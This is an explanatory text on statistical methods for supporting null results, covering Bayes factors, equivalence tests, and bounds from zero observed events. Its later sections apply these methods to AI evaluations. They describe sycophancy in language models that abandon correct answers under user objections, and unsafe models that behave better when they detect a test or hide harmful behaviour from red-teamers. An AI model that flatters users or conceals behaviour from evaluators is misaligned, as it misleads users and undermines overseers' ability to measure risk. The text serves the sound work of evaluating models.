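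The choice of prior can greatly change the Bayes factor. In their example, the mean of 100 observations is 0.1 standard deviations from zero, so *z* is 1. With an inverse-moment prior that peaks at effects of −0.5 and 0.5, the factor is about 150 in favour of the null. With a Cauchy prior that has half of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, it is about 4. The factor of 150 is evidence against medium-sized effects but not against an effect of 0.1, which fits the data better than zero does, though it has almost no probability under the inverse-moment prior. A non-local prior therefore contains a judgement about which effects are too small to count, and researchers have to defend it as they would an equivalence margin.

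### The case for proving the null

In *The Importance of Proving the Null*, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that scientists need a way to support null hypotheses, because many important theories predict that something makes no difference. One of his examples comes from conditioning, in which animals learn that a signal such as a tone predicts food or a shock. Most models of this learning assume that it depends on the number of trials. Daniel Gottlieb tested the hypothesis that only the duration of training matters. One group of eight animals had one trial in each quarter of a session, and another group of six had eight trials in each quarter. The group with fewer trials did not take noticeably longer to learn.

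Gallistel obtained very different Bayes factors from these 14 animals, depending on the alternative:

- The data favour the null by 216 to 1 over the hypothesis that only the number of trials matters, so that the first group should take eight times as long.
- They favour it by 32 to 1 over the hypothesis that the delay lies anywhere between zero and a very large upper limit based on the eightfold prediction.
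- With alternatives scaled to the spread of the data, including the default Cauchy prior, the factor is only between 2.1 and 2.8.

The first comparison is the most convincing because the rival theory made a specific prediction, which failed badly. The last comparison comes closest to testing whether the number of trials has any effect at all, and there the evidence is weak. "Proving the null" therefore overstates the result, although the experiment did discredit the theory that learning depends only on the number of trials.

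Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and other supporters of the method stress that a Bayes factor, unlike a p-value, can favour the null when the data support it and stay close to 1 when the data don't clearly support either hypothesis. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* describes the factor as a comparison of how well each hypothesis predicted the data, giving neither special status. Zoltan Dienes has made a similar argument in psychology, as did Christian Keysers and colleagues for neuroscience in 2020.

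*Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome* used Bayes factors to study people recovering from strokes. After adjustment for other variables, including the total amount of damage, the data favoured no effect of damage to Broca's area by more than eight to one. The same analysis favoured an effect of damage to a nearby nerve tract by more than four to one. This second result is somewhat like a positive control, since it suggests that the measurements could detect the effects of a local injury. But readers cannot tell from either Bayes factor how large an effect of damage to Broca's area the study could rule out.

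Other researchers are more cautious with similar numbers. *Behavioral markers of motor reserve* tested several measures of movement in 50 older people. For two of them, the Bayes factors in favour of no association with a measure of reserve were 2.8 and 3.8. Only the second exceeds the usual threshold of 3, but the paper treats them as equally weak evidence and concludes that neither justifies a claim of absence.

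### The objection that only one alternative lost

Critics reply that a Bayes factor favoring the null shows only that the null predicted the data better than one particular alternative. Data Colada compares this to a horse race, which a horse can win because its opponent is slow. When the real effect is small, the alternative defined by the default prior predicts the data poorly, so the null can do better even though it is false.

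Simonsohn (2015), in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*, simulated studies with 50% power to detect a real effect. The default test wrongly supported the null in about 5% of studies when the effect was 0.64 standard deviations, and about five times as often when it was 0.28. Smaller effects require larger samples for the same power, and the Jeffreys–Lindley formula shows that a larger sample shifts the Bayes factor towards the null when *z* stays the same.

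In his most striking example, a Facebook experiment, seeing pictures of friends who had voted increased voting by 0.39%. The effect was significant (p = 0.02), but the default Bayes factor favoured no effect by 35 to 1. Concluding that the pictures had no effect would probably have been wrong, and even such a small effect could matter in a close election.

Fields (2024), in *Bayes factors cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis*, points to the opposite danger, that a default factor can favour the null when the data are also consistent with medium or large effects. The study with 20 people per group is an example. If its estimate had been exactly zero, even 17 people per group would have been enough for a factor of 3. *Bayes-Factors in Favor of the Nil-Hypothesis are Meaningless* (2019), a post on the blog Replication Index, makes the same complaint about an estimate of 0.05 with a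 standard error of 0.2, objecting that so noisy a study cannot assure anyone that the effect is zero. That is true, but the default factor for that result, about 4.6, does not give such an assurance, because with equal prior odds it leaves an 18% probability that there is an effect.

This problem also affects published work. Simonsohn (2019), in *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers*, found that all ten papers used a default alternative. One paper, with 16 participants, reported a Bayes factor of 4.2 as support for the null. The confidence interval ran from −0.32 to 0.67, and the data were 1.3 times more probable under an effect of 0.2 than under no effect.

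Smithson shows that a Bayes factor can favour the null even when the data favour many specific alternatives over it. Suppose a process with two possible outcomes produces one of them 524 times in 985 trials, or 53.2% of the time. The data favour a rate of exactly 50% by 3.3 to 1 over an alternative that treats every possible rate as equally probable. But they also favour every specific rate between 51.1% and 55.3% over 50% by more than 3 to 1. The Bayes factor supports the null here because 50% predicted the data poorly but the vague alternative predicted them even worse.

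This objection is weaker than it looks, because the rates that fit the data better than 50% are the ones closest to the observed result. When the null is true, some specific alternative will still fit the data more than three times as well in about 14% of studies, since this only requires an estimate about 1.5 standard errors from the null value. If an alternative was chosen because it fits the data, that fit should count for less as evidence. Smithson's example is still a good reason to check whether either hypothesis describes the data well.

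Supporters of Bayes factors accept much of this. *The Butler, The Maid, And The Bayes Factor*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, treats "the Bayes factor supported the null hypothesis" as shorthand for support relative to a particular alternative. Rouder replied to Simonsohn that researchers do not know whether an effect exists, so a method has to perform well in both cases, not only when there is a small effect. That is a reasonable general standard, but a researcher who wants to claim that an effect is absent has to worry most about the case in which it is present and small.

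### Informed priors and sensitivity plots

One answer to the critics is to replace the default alternative with one that represents a real theory. Dienes recommends this, and the original papers on the default test allow for it. Suppose a theory predicts effects of about 0.2, in either direction, and the researcher represents it with a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The Bayes factor for the null falls from 6.1 to 1.7 with 100 people per group and from 3.2 to 1.2 with 20. Neither study can distinguish this theory from the null hypothesis, just as neither study's confidence interval excludes a difference of 0.2.

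If the theory predicts a difference of exactly 0.5, the larger study favours the null by 148 to 1 and the smaller by only 2.7 to 1. An informed prior therefore makes the Bayes factor much better at distinguishing the two studies. But such a prior requires knowledge that researchers often lack, as the false-memory experts' disagreement about the SESOI showed. Dienes considers it easier to say roughly how large an effect a theory predicts than to name the smallest effect that matters. That may be true of a theory already tested in experiments, but not of a suspected side effect or a hidden mechanism that nobody has measured before.

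Researchers who can't agree on a prior can plot the Bayes factor for a range of priors. Datta and colleagues call such a plot a Bayes factor function and label each prior by the effect size it favours, so readers can see which alternatives the data count against. Gallistel plots the odds in favour of the null as a function of the largest effect that the alternative allows. He calls the null "unbeatable" if these odds fall towards 1 as that limit approaches zero but never drop below 1.

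Being unbeatable is a weak standard for the null to meet. If the alternative is symmetric around zero, the null is unbeatable whenever the estimate lies within one standard error of zero. This happens in 68% of studies when the null is true, regardless of sample size, and in about 28% of studies with 20 people per group when the true difference is 0.5. In the running example, the null is unbeatable in both studies. The height of the curve is more informative because it shows whether the data are strong evidence against effects of a relevant size or barely distinguish them from zero.

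### Interval nulls

Another answer is to make the null hypothesis a range of negligible effects instead of exactly zero. Richard Morey and Jeffrey Rouder proposed Bayes factors for this kind of null hypothesis in 2011. In one version, the researcher divides a single prior into the parts inside and outside the range. The Bayes factor is the odds that the effect is inside the range after seeing the data, divided by the odds before seeing the data.

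The table applies this to the running example, with the default prior and a range of −0.3 to 0.3.

| | 100 per group | 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the data that the difference is within 0.3 | 26% | 26% |
| Probability after the data | 96% | 72% |
| Bayes factor for the interval null | 75 | 7 |
| Bayes factor for exact zero | 6.1 | 3.2 |

The results of the two studies now differ much more. Support for the interval also grows exponentially with the sample size if the true effect is strictly inside it, because more data make every effect outside the interval implausible. Support for an exact null grows slowly because the data must distinguish zero from effects very close to it, which an interval null does not require.

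The factor still depends on the prior. With 100 people per group, doubling the prior's width raises the factor from 75 to about 145, because a wider prior gives the range a lower initial probability. The final probability of the range, after seeing the data, stays at about 96%. The smaller study's factor of 7 is also easy to misread, since it leaves a 28% probability that the difference is larger than 0.3. Researchers who report an interval-null factor should therefore also report the final probability.

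### The region of practical equivalence

The psychologist John Kruschke prefers to decide from the updated distribution without calculating a Bayes factor. The researcher first sets a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), which is a range of negligible effects just like the one between the limits of an equivalence test. The next step is to find the 95% highest-density interval, the narrowest interval that contains 95% of the probability after the update. There are three possible decisions:

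- If the whole interval lies inside the region, the researcher accepts the null value for practical purposes.
- If the whole interval lies outside the region, the researcher rejects the null value.
- If the interval lies partly inside and partly outside, the researcher makes no decision.

With a nearly flat prior and 100 people per group, the posterior interval is practically the same as the 95% confidence interval, from −0.23 to 0.33. This interval extends beyond a region of −0.3 to 0.3, so Kruschke's rule gives no decision. The equivalence test (TOST) passed with the same limits because it uses the narrower 90% interval. With the same estimate, Kruschke's rule would need about 123 people per group to accept the null value, while TOST would need about 87 to pass. Simulations can show how often each method makes mistakes.

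The advantage of this rule over a Bayes factor for exact zero is that the width of the prior hardly matters once there are enough data. Doubling the width of the default prior moves the upper end of the interval only from about 0.315 to 0.324, but doubles the Bayes factor. A strongly informative prior can still make a difference. If most of its probability lies inside the region, the researcher may accept the null value even when the study provides little information.

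Smithson notes that some Bayesians recommend such intervals over Bayes factors when an effect can take any value on a continuous scale. The conclusion is again a bounded claim, and it requires a defensible smallest effect size of interest (SESOI). In *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*, Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues, who include both Dienes and advocates of equivalence tests, present the two approaches as separate tools. A Bayes factor directly compares a theory that predicts exactly zero with a rival that predicts a specific effect. An interval, unlike a default Bayes factor, shows whether an effect could be large enough to matter.

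## Simulations and re-analyses of published null claims

In the running example with 100 people per group and a margin of 0.3, the equivalence test passes, Kruschke's rule gives no decision, and the Bayes factor for the interval null is 75. A researcher choosing between these methods needs to know how often each gives the wrong answer. Simulations can measure this because whoever runs them sets the true effect. Checking how well published null claims hold up requires re-analyzing the original data.

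### Three methods on the same simulated data

*Decisions about equivalence* (Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues, 2021) simulated two-group studies and applied all three methods with their conventional settings: TOST at the 5% level, Kruschke's rule with a 95% interval, and an interval-null Bayes factor with a threshold of 3 or 10. TOST and Kruschke's rule rarely detected equivalence in small studies. They generally needed more than 250 people per group for margins of about 0.2 or 0.3, and more for narrower margins. Linde and colleagues therefore recommended the Bayes factor, especially to researchers who cannot recruit many people.

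The table shows roughly how the methods behave in the running example's design, with a margin of 0.3 and the default prior.

| Method | Largest observed difference that passes | Passes if the true difference is 0 | Passes if the true difference is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruschke's rule, 95% interval | 0.03 | 19% | 2% |
| TOST, 5% level | 0.07 | 36% | 4.5% |
| Interval Bayes factor above 10 | 0.21 | 87% | 27% |
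| Interval Bayes factor above 3 | 0.32 | 98% | 55% |

The Bayes factor is much better at detecting a true difference of zero, but it also produces many more false claims (last column). With a threshold of 3, it even supports a claim of absence when the observed difference is slightly larger than the margin. This happens because the default prior assigns a probability of only 26% to the range from −0.3 to 0.3. A Bayes factor of 3 raises that to 51%, and a factor of 10 raises it to 77%.

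Narrower margins make the problem worse. The default prior assigns a 9% probability to differences within 0.1, so a Bayes factor of 3 still leaves a 77% probability that the difference is larger. Campbell and Gustafson note that Linde and colleagues' own simulations had false-positive rates above 60% with this margin.

### Setting the same error rate for every method

Campbell and Gustafson suspected that the Bayes factor's advantage came entirely from its higher error rate, so they repeated the simulation with equal error rates. They combined 51 true differences from 0 to 0.5 with four sample sizes from 50 to 500 per group, three margins and three prior widths, and generated 25,000 datasets for each of the 1,836 combinations. They adjusted the Bayes factor's threshold and the width of Kruschke's interval until each method claimed equivalence in exactly 5% of studies when the true difference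 equaled the margin. They also included the folded-normal test.

After this adjustment, the folded-normal test, Kruschke's rule and the Bayes factor produced claims of equivalence almost equally often in every scenario, and the width of the prior no longer mattered. TOST matched the others in larger studies but had little power when the sample or the margin was small. The three methods also agreed when Campbell and Gustafson set the error rate at 50%, a rate that Linde and colleagues seem to favour for effects exactly at the margin.

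Holding the error rate at 5% required Bayes factor thresholds between 4.0 and 196.2, depending on the scenario, and intervals between 34% and 94% for Kruschke's rule. For the design in the table, the threshold was 58.1 and the interval was 91.3%. Because the initial probability that the difference is within 0.3 is 26%, a threshold of 58.1 amounts to requiring a final probability of about 95%. A wider prior increases the Bayes factor, so it requires a higher threshold. With these settings, all the methods accept equivalence in the running example.

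The simulation shows that the interval Bayes factor does not extract more information from a small study than an equivalence test does. In the running example's design, a Bayes factor with a threshold of 10 would lead to almost the same decisions as an equivalence test at the 27% level, an error rate few researchers would knowingly choose.

### What a Bayesian would still reject

A Bayesian can accept these results but object to the adjustment, because it sets every method by its performance at a single effect size, exactly at the margin. Bayes factor testing has a different aim, which is to minimise the average cost of errors over all the effect sizes in the prior. Suppose that equivalence has a prior probability of *q* and that a false claim of equivalence is *k* times as costly as a missed one. Campbell and Gustafson explain that the researcher should then claim equivalence when the Bayes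 factor exceeds

*k*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

With the default prior and a margin of 0.3, *q* is 0.26. A threshold of 3 then gives the two errors about equal weight, a threshold of 10 gives a false claim 3.4 times the weight of the other error, and the adjusted threshold of 58.1 gives it 20 times the weight. A researcher who thinks a false claim is only a few times worse than the other error has no reason to use 58.1. The worst case may also matter less than it seems, because calling an effect of exactly 0.3 negligible is a small mistake. With a threshold of 10, a true difference of 0.5 would be called negligible only about 2% of the time.

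Frequentists keep the error rate at 5% whatever the sample size, while Bayesians keep the relative seriousness of the errors fixed and let the error rate vary. The two methods can therefore be matched at any given sample size, but each size needs different settings.

*Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024), a reply to Campbell and Gustafson, accepts that the Bayes factor had both higher power and a higher error rate, but argues that the adjusted results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods. Researchers do usually rely on the conventional thresholds, but that is why the error rates at those thresholds matter. For someone claiming that an effect is absent, a false-positive rate of 27% or 55% at the margin is a serious weakness.

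In the original comparison, Linde and colleagues also counted "no decision" and "evidence of a meaningful difference" together as a failure to show equivalence. Göppert, Meyen and Franz repeated the simulations in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes* and counted these outcomes separately. They found that the interval Bayes factor is more often indecisive when there is a meaningful difference than when there is none, which biases the method towards equivalence. Changing the thresholds for both conclusions by the same factor does not remove the bias.

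The bias arises because the two claims require different probabilities. In the running example, with a threshold of 3 in both directions, the researcher can claim equivalence at a 51% probability that the difference is within 0.3, but needs a 90% probability that it is outside that range to claim a meaningful difference. Göppert and colleagues suggest that rules based on intervals may be better for choosing among equivalence, a meaningful difference and no decision.

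### Null results in a test of language models

Real studies can have the same problem with lenient thresholds. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, which is the tendency of a language model to give up a correct answer when a user objects. SycEval uses scripted objections of four strengths and compares those made before the model answers with those made afterwards. Gupta and colleagues noticed that at the two weakest strengths, only the earlier objection names a specific answer, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming an answer.

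They wrote a version of the later objection that also names an answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, this increased the share of replies that agreed with the user by 49.5 percentage points at the lowest strength and 47.5 at the next. The original script already names an answer at the two highest strengths, so the change should have had little effect there. They also moved an instruction about reply format from the objection to the original question, which seemed to make no difference on a second model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows the three null results.

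| Claimed null result | Items | Estimated effect (points) | Bound (points) | Bayes factor for the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an answer, third strength | 39 | +5.9 | ±11.4 | 2.64 |
| Naming an answer, highest strength | 28 | +4.3 | ±9.0 | 3.95 |
| Moving the instruction, Qwen3-4B | 196 | +0.7 | ±4.5 | 11.89 |

Gupta and colleagues set a margin of 4.5 points before running the last test. Only the result with 196 items passes an equivalence test with that margin (p = 0.0415), and it is the only one they call confirmed. The result with 28 items has a Bayes factor of 3.95, above the usual threshold of 3, but its bound is twice the margin. With the default prior, 28 observations of this kind can give a factor of at most about 5, so 3.95 is close to the strongest support a study of this size could provide.

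A bound of 9 points is enough to support Gupta and colleagues' claim that the effect of naming an answer largely disappears when the script already names one. The effect is nearly 50 points at the lower strengths and less than 9 at the highest. The bound would not support a claim that the remaining effect is negligible.

The confirmed result is also limited to the overall rate for one form of the objection. Moving the instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of agreement with the user by 5.1 points, so the procedure can detect an effect of about this size, at least on that model. But when the objection also named an answer, the estimate for Qwen3-4B was −4.8 points (p = 0.26), which is outside the margin, so that result is inconclusive. In the version that passed the equivalence test, the overall rate hardly changed, but the rate at which the model gave up correct answers fell from 32.8% to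 28.8%. The model might therefore still respond to the instruction's position in ways the overall rate doesn't show.

### Null claims in economics

Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, tested published null claims on a larger scale. He collected 279 claims from the abstracts of 158 articles published between 2020 and 2023 in five leading economics journals. Nearly 73% were unqualified, meaning that they did not mention statistical significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence. The most common wording, used in 111 claims, was that one thing has no effect on another. Only ten were worded as finding no evidence of an effect.

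Fitzgerald then re-analysed the claims for which he could reproduce the results from public data. This left 135 claims in 81 articles, supported by 876 estimates. He converted each estimate to two common scales:

- **Standard deviations of the outcome.** Fitzgerald used a margin of 0.2. For a comparison between two groups, this is similar to the scale in the running example.
- **Partial correlation.** This measures how closely two variables move together after adjustment for other variables, on a scale from −1 to 1. Fitzgerald used a margin of 0.1.

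Both margins are Cohen's benchmarks for a small effect. Fitzgerald considers them lenient, because more than a quarter of published estimates in economics are smaller than a partial correlation of 0.1. For each claim, he calculated the share of supporting estimates that failed an equivalence test at the 5% level, then averaged these shares. Depending on how he weighted claims and articles, 36% to 39% of estimates failed with the margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and 61% to 63% with the margin of 0.1 for partial correlations. The abstract of a revised version of *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* gives the same overall range of 36% to 63%.

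The figure is higher partly because of how he calculated the partial correlations. A partial correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√*df*, where *df* (degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of independent pieces of information left after fitting the model. When economists study people in groups such as villages, they often base *df* on the number of groups instead of the number of people. The median estimate came from 3,558 observations but had only 180 degrees of freedom. With a margin of 0.1, an estimate needs about 270 degrees of freedom to have any chance of passing, so more than half of the estimates would have failed whatever their value.

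The result in standard deviations is easier to interpret because it uses each study's own standard error. Even on this scale, an estimate can pass with a margin of 0.2 only if its standard error is below about 0.12, and at least a quarter of the estimates had standard errors of about 0.13 or more. Most of the estimates were small, with a median size of 0.036 standard deviations. Fitzgerald also concludes that imprecision contributed more to the failures than large estimates did.

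### What a failed equivalence test means

Fitzgerald infers that economists probably dismiss many meaningful relationships as negligible or nonexistent. The failure rates show that many published claims lack adequate support, but not how many are false, because an estimate with a standard error of 0.13 fails with a margin of 0.2 even if the true effect is zero. To estimate how many are false, Fitzgerald would need to know how often the effects studied are large enough to matter.

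The tests are also stricter than some of the claims require. Of the full set of 279 claims, 62 ruled out an effect in only one direction, for example that a policy has no positive effect. A large negative estimate would be compatible with that claim but would fail a test with symmetric limits.

Testing estimates separately can also give a different answer from combining them. The median claim rested on four estimates. If four independent studies each had a standard error of 0.13, none could pass alone with a margin of 0.2, but their average would have a standard error of 0.065 and would pass if it were close to zero. Combining can also reveal an effect that most of the separate studies missed, as it did with streptokinase. Estimates in the same economics article often use overlapping data, so combining them may add less precision than in this example.

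Several similar non-significant estimates may be less reassuring than they seem. *Robustness range tests for equality and equivalence* (2026) examines what economists can conclude when different versions of an analysis give similar results. It applies its tests to five prominent papers and supports some of their claims that the results are stable. In other cases, the versions appear to agree, but the estimates are too noisy to show whether they do.

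### What researchers expected and would accept

Fitzgerald also surveyed 62 researchers on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results. He asked what failure rate they expected among the estimates and what rate they would find acceptable. The table gives the median answers and the actual rates.

| Margin | Acceptable | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
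| 0.2 standard deviations | 10.65% | 35.1% | 36–39% |
| 0.1 partial correlation | 12.95% | 38.35% | 61–63% |

The researchers' forecast was accurate for the first margin but much too low for the second. Fitzgerald asked for a separate forecast for the second margin only if respondents said they expected a different rate, and otherwise reused their first answer. This may partly explain why the two forecasts are so close. On average, respondents expected failure rates about 23 percentage points higher than they would accept, so they already distrusted many null claims in leading journals.

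They would also tolerate a lower rate of false claims that an effect exists than of missed effects, by 4.6 points on average. This preference may help explain why weak support for null claims has persisted even though researchers expect it.

The failure rate depends on margins that were not designed for any of the individual studies. Fitzgerald considers standard benchmarks a poor choice for a single research question and uses them only to assess the literature as a whole. He calculated the failure rate for a wide range of margins to show how much the choice matters.

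Reaching the acceptable rate of 10.65% would require a margin of 0.618 standard deviations, and getting below 5% would require 0.942. For partial correlations, the margins are 0.317 for the acceptable rate of 12.95% and 0.616 for 5%. A partial correlation of 0.317 is larger than nearly three-quarters of published estimates in economics, so defending the current practice with that margin would mean calling most of the field's published effects negligible. Low degrees of freedom also inflate the margin needed for partial correlations, which makes this comparison less decisive. But 0.618 standard deviations is about three times Cohen's small effect, and few economists would call an effect of that size negligible.

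Koobs and Koning question whether researchers should test against only one margin. Fitzgerald's curves let readers look up the failure rate across the literature for whatever margin they consider reasonable. For an individual claim, researchers can give readers the same freedom by reporting the smallest margin at which the estimate would pass.

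## What it shows to observe zero events

Researchers sometimes look for an event, such as a side effect or a harmful answer from a chatbot, and never see it. The smallest margin at which such a result would pass is especially easy to calculate because, at a given confidence level, it depends only on the number of trials. It is harder to tell whether anyone would have noticed the event if it had occurred, and whether the trials resemble the cases that matter.

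### The rule of three

Suppose an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Researchers can reject any *p* that makes this probability lower than 5%. The largest *p* they cannot reject is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With ten trials, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%, but from 100 trials on the two barely differ. A rate cannot be below zero, so there is no lower limit to test.

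In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers from a language model. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench test set, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. Zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%, and a model with that rate would still give about 1,400 harmful answers per million prompts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million prompts with no harmful answers.

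### Imperfect detection and surveys for animal disease

If testers detect only a share *s* of the events, the probability of recording none is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, and the bound becomes about 3/(*ns*). For 520 prompts, detecting only half of the events doubles the bound to 1.15%, and detecting only a tenth raises it to 5.7%. The same correction applies to an outcome measure that registers only part of an effect.

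The detection rate *s* is also an estimate. If a detector caught all of 20 known cases, applying the exact formula to its zero misses shows that it catches at least 86% of cases, with 95% confidence. Dividing 0.57% by 0.86 gives a bound of 0.67%. Confidence in that figure is at least 90% rather than 95%, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

Veterinary authorities have used this reasoning for decades, because countries that export livestock often have to show that their herds are free of a disease. They rarely test every animal. Instead they choose a design prevalence, the lowest share of infected animals that the survey has to be able to detect, which plays the part of the smallest effect size of interest. The probability that the survey finds at least one infected animal at that prevalence is

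survey sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *s* × design prevalence)ⁿ.

For a design prevalence of 1% and a survey sensitivity of 95%, officials must test 299 animals if the test never misses an infection, 332 if it detects 90% of infections and 598 if it detects half. *A New Probability Formula for Surveys to Substantiate Freedom from Disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) extended the calculation to small populations and to tests that sometimes flag healthy animals. A test that wrongly flags one healthy animal in 1,000 will produce about ten positives among 10,000 uninfected animals, so officials need a way to check each positive.

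Infection also clusters in herds. Suppose 1% of herds are infected, 20% of the animals in each infected herd have the infection, and the test detects 90% of infected animals. A survey of 340 animals from 340 different herds has a 46% chance of finding the disease. If the 340 animals come from only 17 herds, the chance falls to 15%, because the survey will probably include no infected herd.

A clean survey does not exclude a prevalence below 1%. The survey of 332 animals would miss an infection rate of 0.1% about 74% of the time. Officials can still call a region free of a contagious disease because such a disease seldom stays that rare. It usually dies out or spreads until surveys can detect it. Concluding that the disease is absent, rather than just below 1%, therefore depends on knowing how it spreads. Auditors of language models have no equivalent knowledge, and a behaviour that only one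 unusual phrase triggers can stay at one in a million indefinitely.

The conclusion also goes out of date. If the probability of infection was 50% beforehand, a survey with 95% sensitivity that finds no cases lowers it to 4.8%. A 2% chance of importing the disease over the next year raises it to 6.7%, and a second such survey lowers it to 0.4%. *Demonstrating Freedom from Disease Using Multiple Complex Data Sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) develops a method for updating the probability this way and for combining surveys with other evidence, such as slaughterhouse inspections.

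### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound shows which rates the data exclude, but not how strongly the data favour a low rate over a higher one. Kaur measures this with the likelihood ratio, which is the Bayes factor for two exact hypotheses. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a rate of either 0.001 or 0.0005. The probability of 520 clean answers is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one, so the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the lower one a probability of only 56%.

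The table shows how many clean prompts it takes to do better.

| Purpose of the clean result | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject this rate at the 5% level | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Favour half this rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Favour half this rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Favour half this rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

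The last row would suit a regulator who considers the two rates equally likely and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. AdvBench has enough prompts to support a 10 to 1 conclusion about harms that occur 1% of the time, but far too few for harms that occur 0.01% of the time.

As with other Bayes factors, the strength of the evidence depends on the alternative. Observing zero events in 2,995 prompts favours a rate of exactly zero over 0.1% by 20 to 1, but over 0.01% by only 1.35 to 1, which is very weak evidence. The same result favours a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 4.5 to 1.

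Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts, this is true when the higher of the two rates being compared is above about 0.13%. For example, if the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the lower rate by 14 to 1. One harmful answer also favours the lower rate, by 7 to 1, because either rate would normally produce more than one. No number of clean prompts can prove that a model never produces a harmful answer, though a single confirmed case disproves it.

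### Why discrimination matters more than the number of prompts

Testers can get more evidence from each trial by using a better method. Suppose a method finds harm in a share *s* of unsafe models (its detection rate) and wrongly reports harm in a share *f* of acceptable ones (its false-positive rate). When *n* independent attempts find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

{(1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*)}ⁿ.

In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled team runs an adaptive campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign favours the hypothesis that the model is acceptable by 9 to 1. Fixed prompts that elicit harm at a rate of 0.001 from an unsafe model, and half as often from an acceptable one, would need about 4,400 clean answers to give the same ratio. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failures in a row would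 give less than 8 to 1. Testers who report only a high success rate against unsafe models therefore leave out the rate against acceptable models, which readers also need to interpret a failed campaign.

Measuring *s* requires a positive control, such as a model known to be unsafe, and measuring *f* requires a model known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build unsafe models for use as controls but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. Testers can overestimate *s* from a control if the real target behaves better when it detects a test.

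An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has run one trial rather than a hundred. Even separate campaigns may not be independent. Five failed runs of the 9 to 1 campaign would give odds of 59,049 to 1 if each run had an independent 10% chance of missing the harm. But if the method misses 10% of unsafe models because they hide the behaviour in a way it can never uncover, the odds cannot exceed 10 to 1, however often the team repeats the campaign.

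### Dependent trials and unrepresentative prompts

Results from prompts in a test set are often correlated, like those from animals in the same herd, because prompt writers often produce many variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modeling the dependence itself for the formal bound.

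Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same difficulty. In its model card for Claude 2, an earlier language model, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were more harmful than a refusal. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that produce such a response (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

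Even when trials are independent, observing zero events bounds the event rate only for the mix of prompts tested. If a model misbehaves only on requests that are very rare in the test but common in use, the test alone can't bound the rate in use. That requires an assumption about how much the two mixes differ. For example, if no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. An upper bound of 0.57% in the test then gives an upper bound of 5.7% in use.

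Kaur compared two adversarial test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the test sets match real attacks. A harsh test set may overstate the rate in ordinary use, which would make the bound cautious, but testers have to argue that it does.

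### When the required reliability is too high to test

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered targets such as one catastrophic failure per billion hours for an airliner's flight-control software. For continuous operation, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Showing that the rate is below one per billion hours would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, it would take about 340 years.

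A Bayesian analysis has the same problem. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, a program that has run for *T* hours without failing will survive another *t* hours with probability *T*/(*T* + *t*). After a year without failing, its chance of surviving another year is only 50%. Engineers who claim a failure rate of one in a billion per hour after 10,000 hours of testing must have been almost as confident before they began, because the test added very little evidence.

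Littlewood and Strigini also examined other grounds for confidence, such as good development practices and the use of several independently written versions of a program. They concluded that none of these could add enough confidence to show that software meets such extreme targets. Some programs may well meet them, but nobody can demonstrate this by running the programs.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

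Counting harmful answers discards information about how likely each prompt was to produce one. A prompt with a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer and a prompt with a one in a billion chance will both usually produce none in a small sample. Several recent methods try to measure these small probabilities directly.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set:

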